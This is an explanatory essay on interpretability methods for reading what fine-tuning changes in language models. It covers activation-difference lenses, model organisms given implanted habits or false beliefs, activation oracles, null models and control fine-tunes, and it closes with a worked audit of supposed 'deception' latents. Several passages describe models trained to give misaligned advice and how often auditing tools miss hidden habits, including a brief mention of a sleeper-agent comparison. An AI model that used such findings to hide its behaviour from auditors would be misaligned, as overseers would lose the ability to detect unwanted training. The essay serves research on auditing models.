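Another experiment suggests that the trace does not depend on a single set of directions. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning, removing the five δ̄ directions from the activations throughout. Substantial traces remained in all three models, and the agent's grades fell for only one.

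### Diluting the training data

If the shift comes from training on a single subject, adding other subjects should weaken it. Suppose a constant bias towards baking reduces the loss by g on each cake document and increases it by k on each ordinary one. With r ordinary documents for every cake document, the net benefit per cake document is g − rk. If k equals g, one ordinary document per cake document removes the benefit; if k is ten times g, one for every ten cake documents is enough. With mixed data, the model can also reduce its loss by learning to favour baking only where it is relevant.

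Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding even 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, a 1:1 mix, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. With 80,000, a 1:2 mix, steering with the difference produced text hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered text. Relevant tokens never disappeared completely from the Qwen model. In a separate test on the 1:2 models, removing the shift increased the loss on the fine-tuning data by only about half as much as it had without the web texts.

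Mixing also affected what the models learned. The researchers measured belief in the false facts with multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, and a task in which the model chose the more likely of two descriptions of the world. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace dropped to the baseline at the lowest mixing ratio, but the belief score also dropped. The weaker trace may therefore partly reflect weaker learning. The belief scores of the other two models fell much less. Training on fewer false documents also reduced both the trace and the belief.

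The trace and the behaviour separate more clearly in the models trained on harmful advice. When the researchers mixed unrelated chats into the training data, the trace shrank, but the models still gave misaligned answers nearly as often. The subject of the advice affected the rate of misalignment far more than mixing did. Much of the original trace was evidently not needed for the behaviour. But some of it remained, and the agent that used it still did better than the best chat-only agent.

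The trace a researcher finds also depends on the method used to read it. Kocher and colleagues compared the models' output probabilities instead of their middle-layer activations, and this method found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixing ratio up to 1:2. Some information about the fine-tuning subject therefore remains in a mixture that makes ADL much less informative, possibly because a middle-layer direction need not resemble any word until later layers have processed it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tries to allow for this with the Jacobian lens, which multiplies δ̄ by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer alters the final activations, before converting the result to words.

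### Chat training leaves little to read

Under the overfitting account, ordinary chat training should leave no readable topic, because it covers thousands of subjects. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three models and found no clear difference between the ADL results and the baselines. The one apparent exception was Qwen3 1.7B, where the relevant tokens were seven Chinese phrases at a single position, with meanings such as "under the condition" and "on this basis". The chat data are not public, so nobody could check whether such phrases were common in them.

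This null result is weaker than it looks. The training data were unavailable, so the grader had to work from a generic description of chat training, and it is hard to say which words would be relevant to becoming an assistant. Chat training could also shift every activation by a constant amount without leaving a trace that Patchscope can express as a topic. So the experiment shows only that ADL doesn't find the same sort of trace, not that chat training leaves no constant shift.

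Less narrow specialised training gives intermediate results. Three models that other researchers had trained to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images showed almost no relevant tokens, and steering had only a small effect. Even so, an agent that had the ADL results but could not ask the models any questions did better than a chat-only agent that could ask 50. It lost that advantage when allowed five questions, apparently because it could not send the models images and got sidetracked by describing imaginary ones.

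### Sixty-one organisms with matched behaviour

A narrow fine-tune differs from ordinary post-training in more than its range of subjects. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) varied the training method while trying to keep the resulting behaviour the same. They built 61 model organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each organism had one of three harmless habits: stating eight false facts about cake baking, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines when discussing military matters.

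They trained the finished chat model further in three standard ways: on transcripts that demonstrated the habit, on documents that described or implied it, or on pairs of answers with one marked as preferred (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Each was done with the special data alone and with a 1:1 mixture of special and unrelated data, making six methods in total.

The seventh method, integrated DPO, adds the habit during the model's ordinary post-training. OLMo's developers have published their training data, so the researchers could repeat the original preference stage on about 378,000 pairs of answers, changing or adding less than 2.5 percent of them to teach the habit. This is much closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident, and it dilutes the special data far more than a 1:1 mixture does.

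A model organism that constantly mentions submarines will be easier to identify than one that rarely does, regardless of how each was trained. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until organisms with the same habit showed it about equally often on relevant prompts.

| Habit (OLMo) | Model without the habit | Organisms in the main analysis |
|---|---|---|
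| False cake facts | 3% | 23–31% |
| Italian food | 3% | 9–15% |
| Submarines | 21% | 75–81% |

The match is less close for Italian food than it looks from the percentages, because ordinary OLMo already favours it in 3 percent of answers. Training added about 6 points in one organism and 11.5 in another, almost twice as much. The organisms rarely showed their habits on unrelated prompts. The researchers left the document-trained submarine organisms out of the main analysis because an investigator could often guess the OLMo versions' habit from ordinary outputs alone.

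The main test used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. The oracle described the information in activation differences from 20 prompts unrelated to the habits. A second language model, which wasn't told the habit, read the descriptions and guessed what fine-tuning had introduced. Judges that were told the habit then graded the guesses.

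Results varied widely between organisms that behaved alike. Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest oracle score for essentially every habit and base model, although the logit lens worked comparatively well on the Italian-food version. Submarine organisms trained on newly generated examples were harder to interpret than those trained on adapted real ones, though both showed the behaviour at similar rates. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference in three repetitions, so luck in a single run probably doesn't explain the variation. But those repetitions used only the cake facts, which were already hard to detect in most organisms.

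### Students that learn the habit from a model

The researchers then used each organism as a teacher. They had it answer prompts related to its habit, and trained a clean copy of the *other* base model on those answers until the copy showed the habit about as often as its teacher. This process, called distillation, produced 96 students, and the researchers report on 87 of them. Switching base models prevents subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait, as the cat model did.

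Oracle accuracy averaged 41.1 percent for the directly trained organisms and 16.3 percent for the students of trained teachers, and it was lower for the students on every habit and both base models. Students of DPO teachers were the hardest to interpret, at 5.6 percent, against 28.9 percent for students of transcript-trained teachers and 21.7 percent for students of document-trained ones. The 5.6 percent figure is within the range of the noise floors that Szablewski and colleagues estimated by having judges look for one habit in organisms trained for another.

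They report each organism's score from the better of two layers, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) does the same in its replication of the pipeline. This slightly raises all the scores but is unlikely to produce a gap between 41 and 16 percent.

Style may explain this. The original training examples may differ in style from what the model would normally write, and the model picks up that difference along with the habit. A student trains only on its teacher's answers, which express the habit in a chat model's usual style. If so, much of what the oracle detected in the teachers was the unusual style of their training data.

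The study did not test this explanation directly, and one of its results fits it poorly. Some teachers had no special training and showed the habit only because of an instruction in their prompt. Their answers should also have been in a chat model's ordinary style, yet their students were relatively easy for the oracle to interpret. This comparison does not isolate the effect of style, though, because those teachers mentioned their habits in up to 12.5 percent of answers to unrelated prompts, and some of their students did so too, to a lesser degree. A better test would measure how unlikely each training set is under the starting model and check whether that predicts oracle accuracy.

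### How far the two studies disagree about mixing

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the matched organisms harder to interpret. In eight comparisons between mixed and unmixed OLMo organisms, oracle accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. Among students, mixing lowered accuracy by 17.4 points when their teachers had learned from transcripts and raised it by 9.8 points when their teachers had learned from documents. Szablewski and colleagues contrast this with the earlier finding that even a 1:0.1 mixture weakens the trace.

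Part of the disagreement comes from using different tools. The earlier study read the differences with Patchscope and steering, while the eight comparisons used an activation oracle. The newer study also used the logit lens, which is closer to the earlier method. Many of those results were too weak to use, but the usable ones moderately favoured the view that mixing makes organisms harder to interpret. The steering results were too sparse to decide either way.

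The two studies also held different things constant. Minder and colleagues fixed the number of false documents while the strength of the belief varied, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour roughly fixed while the training varied. The number of examples of the habit that each OLMo organism was trained on can be calculated from the published training settings, since half of each mixed dataset was unrelated to the habit.

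| Habit and training data | Unmixed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cake, preference pairs | 2,688 | 6,752 |
| Cake, transcripts | 3,584 | 3,360 |
| Cake, documents | 960 | 720 |
| Italian food, preference pairs | 2,560 | 128 |
| Italian food, transcripts | 1,632 | 1,952 |
| Italian food, documents | 224 | 576 |
| Submarines, preference pairs | 368 | 320 |
| Submarines, transcripts | 1,040 | 1,520 |

Some mixed organisms were trained on more than twice as many examples of the habit as their unmixed counterparts. The mixed Italian-food organism trained on preference pairs had only a twentieth as many examples as its counterpart, but ten times the learning rate. Each comparison therefore combines the effect of the unrelated data with that of whatever else the researchers changed to equalise the behaviour. The two effects can cancel out, and the total is unlikely to be the same in all eight cases.

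The matched design tells a benchmark designer whether the mixed organism is harder to interpret when two organisms behave alike. Apparently this can't be assumed. The fixed-data design is better for finding out where the trace comes from, because it adds ordinary text while keeping the false documents the same. But the added text also means more training steps, so ruling those out as the cause would require a control with extra steps on something else.

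The newer study may also have had less of a trace to remove. Its unmixed cake organism was trained on 960 documents, compared with 40,000 in the earlier study, and Minder and colleagues had found that training on fewer documents weakens the trace. The unrelated data also differed. For the organisms trained on transcripts and preference pairs, they came from a dataset in which about 36 percent of the entries were duplicates, so the mixture was less varied than intended.

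The two groups therefore disagree mostly about what to recommend. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while keeping the intended behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues show that a 1:1 mixture does not guarantee a realistic test, and recommend trying each method on organisms made in several ways, including integrated and distilled ones. The integrated organisms' low scores fit both views, because their special data were both heavily diluted and part of a normal training stage, and nobody has separated those two factors.

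### From narrow organisms to ordinary post-training

If a method identifies the subject of a narrow fine-tune, it can detect a strong shift that is present on almost any text. This is useful to an auditor who suspects that somebody has fine-tuned a public model on a single kind of material. But it is much weaker evidence that the method would work on a chat model from a large developer, where an unwanted behaviour might come from 1 or 2 percent of a varied dataset and the subject of that data might not appear in the average activation difference.

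Naming the subject also doesn't show that a method can find the behaviour. An agent that reports "baking" for the cake model has learned something true about the training data, but an auditor would also need to know that the baking advice is wrong. Claims about detecting false beliefs or hidden goals should rest on details that the topic alone would not reveal, and ADL recovered those details much less often than the topic.

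The best current evidence about more realistic cases comes from the integrated organisms, but it covers only small models, harmless habits and one stage of post-training. Oracle accuracy on these organisms averaged 10.8 percent. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a hidden habit of this kind. If the oracle detects such habits 10.8 percent of the time and never gives a false alarm, one negative test would lower that probability only to 47 percent. If the oracle instead detected them 41.1 percent of the time, its average accuracy for all the directly trained organisms, the probability would fall to 37 percent. An auditor who relied on the higher figure would be more reassured by a negative result than the evidence from realistic training justifies.

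## Null models and what each one rules out

A null model is a system known to lack the property that a researcher claims to have found. The researcher puts it through the same analysis as the real model, and a result that appears in both needs another explanation. The obvious null hypothesis for two language models, that they do not differ, is almost always false because training changes nearly every weight. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, checked the weights of several small models after fine-tuning and found that at most about one in 100,000 had kept its old value.

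The result of a test against "no difference" depends mostly on how much text the researcher used. Suppose training raises a latent's activation by an average of 0.01 units, and the change varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 1 unit. On 400 tokens, the standard error is 0.05 units, so the shift is undetectable. On a million tokens, the standard error is 0.001 units, so the same shift is ten standard errors from zero and highly significant.

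The useful test is whether the change is larger than the one that training without the claimed content would produce. Each null model in the table approximates that training more closely than the one before it.

| Null model | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | The method invents differences | Any change to the weights would do |
| Random weights | The text and the architecture are enough | The starting model already had the property |
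| Random rotation, or random change of the same size | Any direction or change of that size would do | Any real training would do |
| Shuffled labels | Correct labels make no difference | Something else varies with the labels |
| Second seed | Two runs of one recipe differ this much | The recipe matters, not the content |
| Sibling model | Training that both models share is responsible | The siblings differ in other ways |
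| Matched control fine-tune | Any training of this kind would do | Only part of the content matters |

The order is approximate because the nulls test different kinds of claims. For example, shuffling a probe's labels tests a claim about one model, while training with a second seed tests a claim about a training recipe.

### Two copies of one model

The training loss in *Delta-Crosscoder* rewards latents that account for small differences between models, so the method might find differences that don't exist. *Delta-Crosscoder* checks this by running the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each latent, the length of its direction in one copy is divided by the sum of its lengths in both, which gives 0.5 if the lengths are equal. Every latent outside the part of the dictionary reserved for shared latents scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so its two lengths differed by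 at most about 3 percent.

An L1 crosscoder could in principle fail this test, because latent decoupling can occur even between identical models. But the test is lenient. Identical copies have identical activations on the same text, so the part of the loss meant to capture differences has nothing to fit. An auditor faces a harder case, with many real differences, most of them meaningless. Running the method on two fine-tunes that differ only in the order of their training data would show how many latents stand out in that case.

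The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 0 percent over ten model organisms, compared with 40 to 60 percent for other crosscoders. These are actually miss rates, because they count the organisms for which a method found no latent that influenced the behaviour. Measuring false positives requires comparisons where there is no difference to find, such as the identical pair.

### Networks that have learned nothing

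*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a dead salmon that seemed to respond to photographs in a brain scanner, repeats the demonstration with a language model. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights. They averaged the activations over each sentence and tested many components of the averages for correlation with the review's sentiment. Some correlations passed the 5 percent significance threshold, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

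Correcting for the number of tests would remove those correlations. The paper's appendix covers harder cases, where a result is far better than chance but no better than a random network's. The researchers trained probes for three tasks on a language model and on 100 randomised versions of it.

On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised models. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can use sentiment information already in the text, for example by learning that the vector for "awful" indicates a negative review. Training may still add sentiment information, since the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers and a test on only 1,000 sentences could have missed a real difference.

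On parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised models. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the model Pythia-160M. This time the researchers kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the network, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, the figure was about 38 percent. The final trained layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations but only slightly in absolute terms, evidently because randomised networks vary so little.

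Conneau and colleagues (2018) and Hewitt and Manning (2019) found that probes could recover linguistic properties surprisingly well from randomised embeddings. Researchers responded by limiting how complex a probe could be and by developing amnesic probing, which removes a property from the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Another safeguard is the control task, in which the same probe learns arbitrary labels, such as a random category for each word. If it learns these almost as well as the real labels, its accuracy reflects the probe's flexibility more than what the model encodes. Heap and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which produce apparently interpretable latents even for transformers with random weights. A readable label alone is therefore not evidence that a model learned anything.

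A random network is usually too weak a null for a study of fine-tuning. A "baking instructions" latent in the cake model might easily beat this null, but the same latent in the starting model might too, so the result wouldn't show that fine-tuning changed the latent.

### What a null model cannot fix

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

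- Estimation error: the result depends on the prompts, seeds or settings, or the researcher omitted a correction for multiple tests.
- Misspecification: no explanation of the chosen type fits well, for example because a concept does not correspond to a single direction.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the researcher shows that a probe can decode a concept, but claims that the network computes it.

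Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and null models expose much of the mismatch between measurements and claims. Neither solves non-identifiability, which the researchers consider the deepest problem. In their example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. Both would easily beat a random network. To find the fault in the A-only explanation, a researcher has to intervene by setting B to 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which that explanation does not predict.

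Better methods can fix some of these failures. In crosscoders, BatchTopK prevented most of the false novelties that the L1 penalty had produced, although researchers needed a separate check, Latent Scaling, to establish that those novelties were false. Some people would argue that all of these failures belong to particular methods and that better ones will fix them. The paper replies that many proposed fixes, including simpler probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one at a time.

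Others are realists, who think that a network implements one particular algorithm and that interpretability should discover it. The researchers do not deny this, but point out that a realist still needs evidence that favours the true algorithm over its rivals. They argue that pragmatists, who judge an explanation by its usefulness, also need a null for their benchmarks. If an auditing tool names the right topic for half of fine-tuned models, pragmatists also need to know how often it names the same topic for models without that fine-tuning. The researchers exempt exploratory work from this requirement because it aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

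### Random rotations and random changes

A random rotation control applies the same rotation to every activation. This preserves their lengths and the angles between them, but they no longer line up with the directions the model's later layers respond to. Rotating the cake model's average activation difference gives a vector of the same length in a random direction. If Patchscope also turned that vector into "Culinary", the original result would be little evidence of what fine-tuning changed.

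Rotating the activations is an informative null only for methods that depend on directions fixed in advance, such as the logit lens or an already trained dictionary. A standard linear probe learns its own direction from the data, so it would reach its original accuracy on every rotation, whether or not the finding was real.

Random weight updates can serve as a null model for claims based on effective rank, which measures how many directions a weight matrix uses. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues found that post-training hardly alters the effective rank of a model's weight matrices and took this as evidence that post-training is superficial. Altaf added random updates to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of its real post-training update. The effective rank changed by only about 0.5 percent, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 6 percent.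 The real update changed the effective rank by 0.13 percent and produced a chat model that solved 64.5 percent of the problems. An almost unchanged effective rank is therefore compatible with either a better model or a much worse one.

Null models usually protect against mistaking noise for a discovery. Here the null protects against the opposite error of concluding that nothing happened when the measure hardly responds to anything.

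Altaf also examined the updates themselves. The update to a weight matrix is a sum of separate directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. Its stable rank is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ÷ σ₁².

The stable rank is 100 if 100 directions are equally strong and close to 1 if one direction dominates. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B as fractions of the maximum possible rank.

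| Source of the update | Stable rank |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.436 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.093 |
| Python code | 0.094 |
| Wikipedia articles with the words shuffled | 0.042 |
| Preference training | 0.053 |
| Preference training with half the preferences swapped | 0.055 |

The instruction-tuning update has a stable rank 4.5 times lower than noise, but almost any difference between trained models looks structured compared with noise. Altaf found this by accident when comparing the obvious pair of OLMo 2 1B checkpoints, the released base model and the instruction-tuned model. Their weights had a cosine similarity of 0.00, which showed that the two were unrelated. The instruction-tuned model's true parent was a checkpoint that the developers had published separately. The difference between the unrelated models had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080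 of the real fine-tuning update and far below the 0.336 of noise. Computing the cosine similarity first would prevent this mistake and takes almost no compute.

The choice of measure also affects how different the update looks from noise. Altaf counted the directions at least 1 percent as strong as the strongest, and found that instruction tuning used 97 percent of all possible directions, compared with 99.6 percent for noise. This count and the stable rank are both correct, because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones.

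### Shuffled labels

Shuffling labels breaks the link between examples and their labels while leaving everything else in place. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) applied this to five large networks pretrained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. Probes trained to identify which of two datasets a recording came from reached a perfect AUROC of 1.000 for all five networks. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC was between 0.488 and 0.506, about the same as guessing.

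The probes had therefore not succeeded just by being flexible enough to fit anything. But the datasets came from different hospitals, with different equipment and patients, and shuffling the labels cannot show which of these differences the probes had detected. Similarly, a probe that distinguishes a cake model reading recipes from its starting model reading news would pass a shuffled-label test just because the texts differ.

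Researchers can also scramble the labels used in fine-tuning. Altaf trained one model on 10,000 preference pairs and a control on the same pairs, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half. The control had the same prompts, answers and amount of training, but no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, the model trained on the original labels favoured the better answer 65 percent of the time, and the control did so 51 percent of the time.

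Despite this difference in behaviour, the two updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank. Altaf also measured how far their strongest directions overlapped, on a scale where 1 means they span the same space and random directions score 0.02 to 0.04. The real update overlapped by 0.27 with the control and by 0.28 with a second run on real preferences. These measures probably miss what the model learned, since its behaviour did change but, judged by them alone, almost nothing in the update came from learning the preferences. The result comes from one small model with fairly weak preference learning, and the control shared its unswapped pairs with the real run.

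### A second seed

Repeating a training run with the same recipe shows how much difference to expect from chance. In Altaf's experiments on Qwen, updates from two runs on the same kind of text overlapped by only 0.26 to 0.32, while updates from different kinds of text overlapped by 0.20 to 0.22. The content does influence the directions of the updates, but much less than a reader would guess from the 0.20 to 0.22 overlap alone.

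In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) compared the effect of pretraining with the variation across random seeds. They fine-tuned six models on five datasets, running each combination five times from pretrained weights and five times from random ones. Pretraining improved the average result by more than twice the standard deviation across seeds in only 5 of the 30 combinations. They describe this threshold as a rule of thumb. A formal rank test on five pairs of runs cannot produce a two-sided p-value below 2 ÷ 2⁵, or 0.0625, even if the pretrained model scores higher in every pair.

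What a new "seed" changes can differ between datasets. On two of the five datasets, each new seed also drew a different set of test subjects, so the spread across seeds combined variation from training with variation from the choice of subjects. On the other three, only the training run changed. A study of fine-tuning should state whether a new seed changes the order of the data, the sample of documents, or both.

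Jeon and colleagues also show how comparison with a random network can correct an explanation of differences between layers. In a model they had built themselves, an early layer predicted imagined movements with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the output layer. An untrained copy of the network had the same early peak, so the peak is not evidence that pretraining taught the early layer something that later layers lost.

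### Siblings

Szablewski and colleagues compare a model organism with a reference model that is either an ancestor, meaning a model it descends from, or a sibling, meaning another descendant of that ancestor. They used ancestors in their main experiments and siblings in an additional analysis.

The choice matters most for a habit that developers introduce during ordinary post-training. Suppose a small share of the examples in a preference stage teach a preference for Italian food. A comparison with the ancestor includes everything the stage taught. A sibling that went through the same stage without the Italian-food examples has learned most of the same things, so the difference between the siblings should mostly concern food. If the developer has already released such a sibling, this comparison needs no new training.

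A sibling comparison is noisier than a comparison with the ancestor if both siblings went through their own training runs. If the noise in each run is independent and the same size, the difference between siblings has about 1.4 times as much noise. The siblings may also differ in ways unrelated to the claim. The pretrained model that Bricken and colleagues substituted for their sleeper agent was only loosely comparable, but it was enough to show that relevant-looking latents could appear without sleeper training.

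### Matched control fine-tunes

A matched control is a sibling that the researcher trains to differ only in the claimed content. In the stable-rank table, the Wikipedia and code runs are the matched controls for instruction tuning. Altaf used the same starting model, optimiser settings and number of training tokens for all three. Their stable ranks differ by less than 0.005, so the low value for instruction tuning reflects fine-tuning in general.

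Content can still matter. On SmolLM2-360M, the stable rank was 0.034 for code, 0.025 for instruction tuning and 0.020 for Wikipedia, while changing the seed moved it by no more than 0.0003. Those differences are real, but instruction tuning falls between two kinds of ordinary text. The lowest values on both models came from articles with shuffled words, which contain little to learn beyond word frequencies. Altaf could not explain this result, but it rules out treating a concentrated update as a sign of meaningful learning.

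Runs often can't be matched on everything. Because Python files are long, the code run on Qwen used the same number of tokens as instruction tuning but made only 680 weight updates, compared with 1,840. When Altaf matched the number of updates instead, the code run used more than twice as many tokens and its stable rank rose from 0.094 to 0.114. That change is much larger than any difference between the original three runs.

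Using the same settings for pretrained and randomly initialised networks can be unfair. Jeon and colleagues gave the randomly initialised networks a higher learning rate, because they would have learned too little at the rate that suited the pretrained ones, which would have made pretraining look better than it was. Pretraining's worst result was a drop of 0.29 in AUROC, and the drop remained when they repeated that comparison with equal learning rates.

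When a control differs from the main run in more than one way, any of those differences could explain the result. Zare fine-tuned an EEG network on one population, using either correct or scrambled diagnoses, then tested it on another population to see whether any benefit depended on the diagnoses. But the runs in one pair had different training schedules, and those in the other had different seeds and final probe settings. Zare therefore treats these comparisons as descriptive.

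Zare's other results show why one null is not enough. On recordings from patients with and without dementia, a network called REVE scored 0.570 with its pretrained weights and 0.667 with random ones, so pretraining gave no advantage. On epileptic seizures, pretrained REVE scored 0.793 and the random version 0.691, so pretraining had apparently taught it something useful. But a conventional classifier using hand-designed features scored 0.739 on seizures, and the 95 percent confidence interval for REVE's advantage over it ran from −0.4 to 11.2 percentage points. That interval includes zero, so the result doesn't establish that REVE outperforms older methods.

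For the cake model, a good control would replace the false documents with accurate ones, written by the same language model in the same formats. The match would still be imperfect because the starting model already gives 350°F as the baking temperature for cakes. It would therefore predict the accurate documents more easily, and training on them might change it less. Researchers should report the size of both updates for this reason. They could also add a control with unfamiliar but true facts, which would help separate the effect of falsehood from that of novelty.

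### How many null runs are enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns null models into a significance test. The researcher runs the analysis on B null models and computes

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) ÷ (B + 1).

If the real model is no different from the B null models, each of the B + 1 results is equally likely to be the largest. The p-value therefore cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1), however extreme the real result is. The minimum is 0.5 with one null model, 0.25 with three, 0.048 with twenty and 0.0099 with a hundred.

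The number of null models limits how small a p-value can be, which is a problem if the researcher tests every latent separately. With 16,384 latents, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of about 0.000003, which would take more than 300,000 null models. The researcher can instead repeat the whole search on each null model, record only the largest change, and compare the largest change in the real model with those maximums. This is a single test, so twenty null models are enough, and it accounts for the researcher having picked the top latent.

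Twenty random rotations take very little compute if the researcher has stored the activations and uses an existing dictionary. If the method trains a new dictionary for every comparison, each rotation requires another training run. *Delta-Crosscoder* used about 200 million tokens for one training run.

Control fine-tunes take far more computation. Altaf's instruction-tuning run on Qwen2.5-0.5B took 2.8 hours on one small graphics processor, so twenty such runs would take 56 hours. Preference-training runs took between 3.6 and 8.6 hours each, so twenty would take roughly three to seven days. Computation grows roughly in proportion to model size, so twenty instruction-tuning controls for an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 16 times as much as for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

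Testing against rotations takes less compute than training control models but cannot replace it, even though both tests can return p = 0.048. Twenty rotations can show that a particular direction matters, but not whether the false cake facts produced it. A single control fine-tune is more informative on that question, although it cannot give a p-value below 0.5. If the control shows the same change as the cake model, there is already reason to doubt that the false facts caused the change.

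Researchers can reach a low p-value with fewer runs by repeating the real fine-tune as well as the control. Suppose they train three cake models and three controls, each with its own seed. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six models, so if the false facts make no difference, the chance that all three cake models score higher than all three controls is 1 in 20. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.05. With a single cake model, they would need 19 controls to reach it. With four models of each kind, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 70, or 0.014. At 2.8 hours a run, six models take about 17 hours and eight take about 22.

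If there is only one cake model and a few controls, the researcher can assume that the controls' results follow a normal distribution. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the cake model's result must then be about 5 standard deviations from the controls' average to be significant with three controls, 3 with five, or 2.1 with twenty. A few controls are therefore useful when the effect is large, but three are too few to check whether the results are normally distributed.

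## What each kind of claim should be required to show

A study of fine-tuning needs only the controls that rule out the known ways its claim could be wrong. The table sorts claims roughly by strength and gives the smallest set of controls each one needs.

| Claim | Controls it needs | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Something differs | Both models read the same text. Fresh prompts give the size of the change. The same search finds smaller changes when the two models randomly swap places on each prompt. | Different texts produce differences without any training, and the prompts that selected a latent exaggerate its change. |
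| The difference has this content | New texts test the label, including texts that fit rival labels and tokens where the latent is weakly active. The labeller doesn't know the subject of the training. | The top examples show only the strongest activity, and a labeller who expects a subject will tend to find it. |
| It is new | The starting model lacks the direction on the latent's own texts and on a large, varied collection. | A dictionary can miss or split an old concept, and the starting model may use the concept on other texts. |
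| This training content caused it | Several matched control fine-tunes lack the content, and several fresh fine-tunes include it. | The starting model reveals only the total effect of training, and random changes to a model don't resemble training. |
| It produces the behaviour | Returning the latent to its starting level removes a measured share of the behaviour. Edits of the same size to other latents remove less. | Strong steering shows that a direction can produce the behaviour, not how much of the behaviour comes from it. |

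Every kind of claim requires a difference between the starting model and the fine-tuned one, but the claims are otherwise independent. A change can produce the behaviour without being new, and a control fine-tune can show that the false facts caused a change even if nobody knows how to label it. To support a claim of novelty, a researcher can report at most that a search of a certain size did not find the concept in the starting model.

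### An audit of twenty "baking deception" latents

Suppose a research group fine-tunes a chat model on 40,000 false documents in which cakes bake at 450°F. The group trains a sparse autoencoder on activations from both the starting model and the fine-tuned one, runs both models on the same 400 baking questions, and keeps the twenty latents whose activity rose most. All twenty were inactive in the starting model on these questions. A language model, given information about the false documents, labels each latent based on the ten questions that activate it most strongly, and it labels all twenty as forms of "baking deception". Steering the starting model with the top latent makes it recommend 450°F in most answers. The group concludes that training on falsehoods created twenty new deception latents, which make the model deceive people about cakes.

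An auditor first checks the claim that something differs between the models. Both models read the same questions, so a difference in the data can't explain the result. On 400 new questions, the claim holds for fourteen of the latents, which rise by about half as much as the group reported. The other six no longer differ.

The auditor tests the content by having the fine-tuned model read false cake recipes, accurate recipes for various foods, lies about subjects other than food, and ordinary web pages. A latent for baking deception should respond to the false recipes but not the accurate ones, and a latent for deception in general should respond to the other lies. None of the fourteen latents shows either pattern. Eleven respond to any recipe, one responds to numbered instructions, and two respond to mentions of very hot ovens, including those in accurate pizza recipes.

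"Deception" was also a doubtful word, because a model that deceives gives an answer it internally represents as false, and the training documents presented 450°F as true. Slocum and colleagues' probes often failed to distinguish plausible implanted claims from true statements, which suggests a mistaken belief rather than a lie.

The claim of novelty fails when the auditor runs the starting model on a few million tokens of varied text, because all fourteen latents are active somewhere in that text. The starting model already uses the two hot-oven latents for pizza and crusty bread, and fine-tuning led it to use them for cakes too.

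To find out whether the false facts caused this, the auditor trains four more cake models on the false documents and four controls on accurate cake documents in the same formats. The auditor excludes the original cake model because the group used it to select the latents. The auditor also switches to a dictionary trained only on the starting model, so that the measurements don't favour either set of models. The eleven recipe latents rise about equally in both sets, so the false facts did not cause that rise. One hot-oven latent rises more in every new cake model than in any control. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 70, or about 0.03 after correction for testing two latents. The other hot-oven latent rises in only two of the new cake models, so its original rise may have been specific to one training run.

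Finally, the auditor tests how much the remaining latent contributes to the behaviour. The new cake models recommend 450°F in 80 percent of their answers about cakes, and the starting model never does. Setting that latent to its level in the starting model, token by token, lowers the figure to 60 percent. Edits of the same size to ten other latents change it by at most 3 percentage points. The latent therefore accounts for about a quarter of the behaviour, which the group's steering experiment could not have shown.

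One of the twenty latents passes the audit, but with a different label. Training on the false documents made the model apply an existing representation of very hot ovens to cakes, and this contributes to its wrong answers. Only the claim about the cause required the audit's eight fine-tuning runs.

### What brain imaging's reforms achieved

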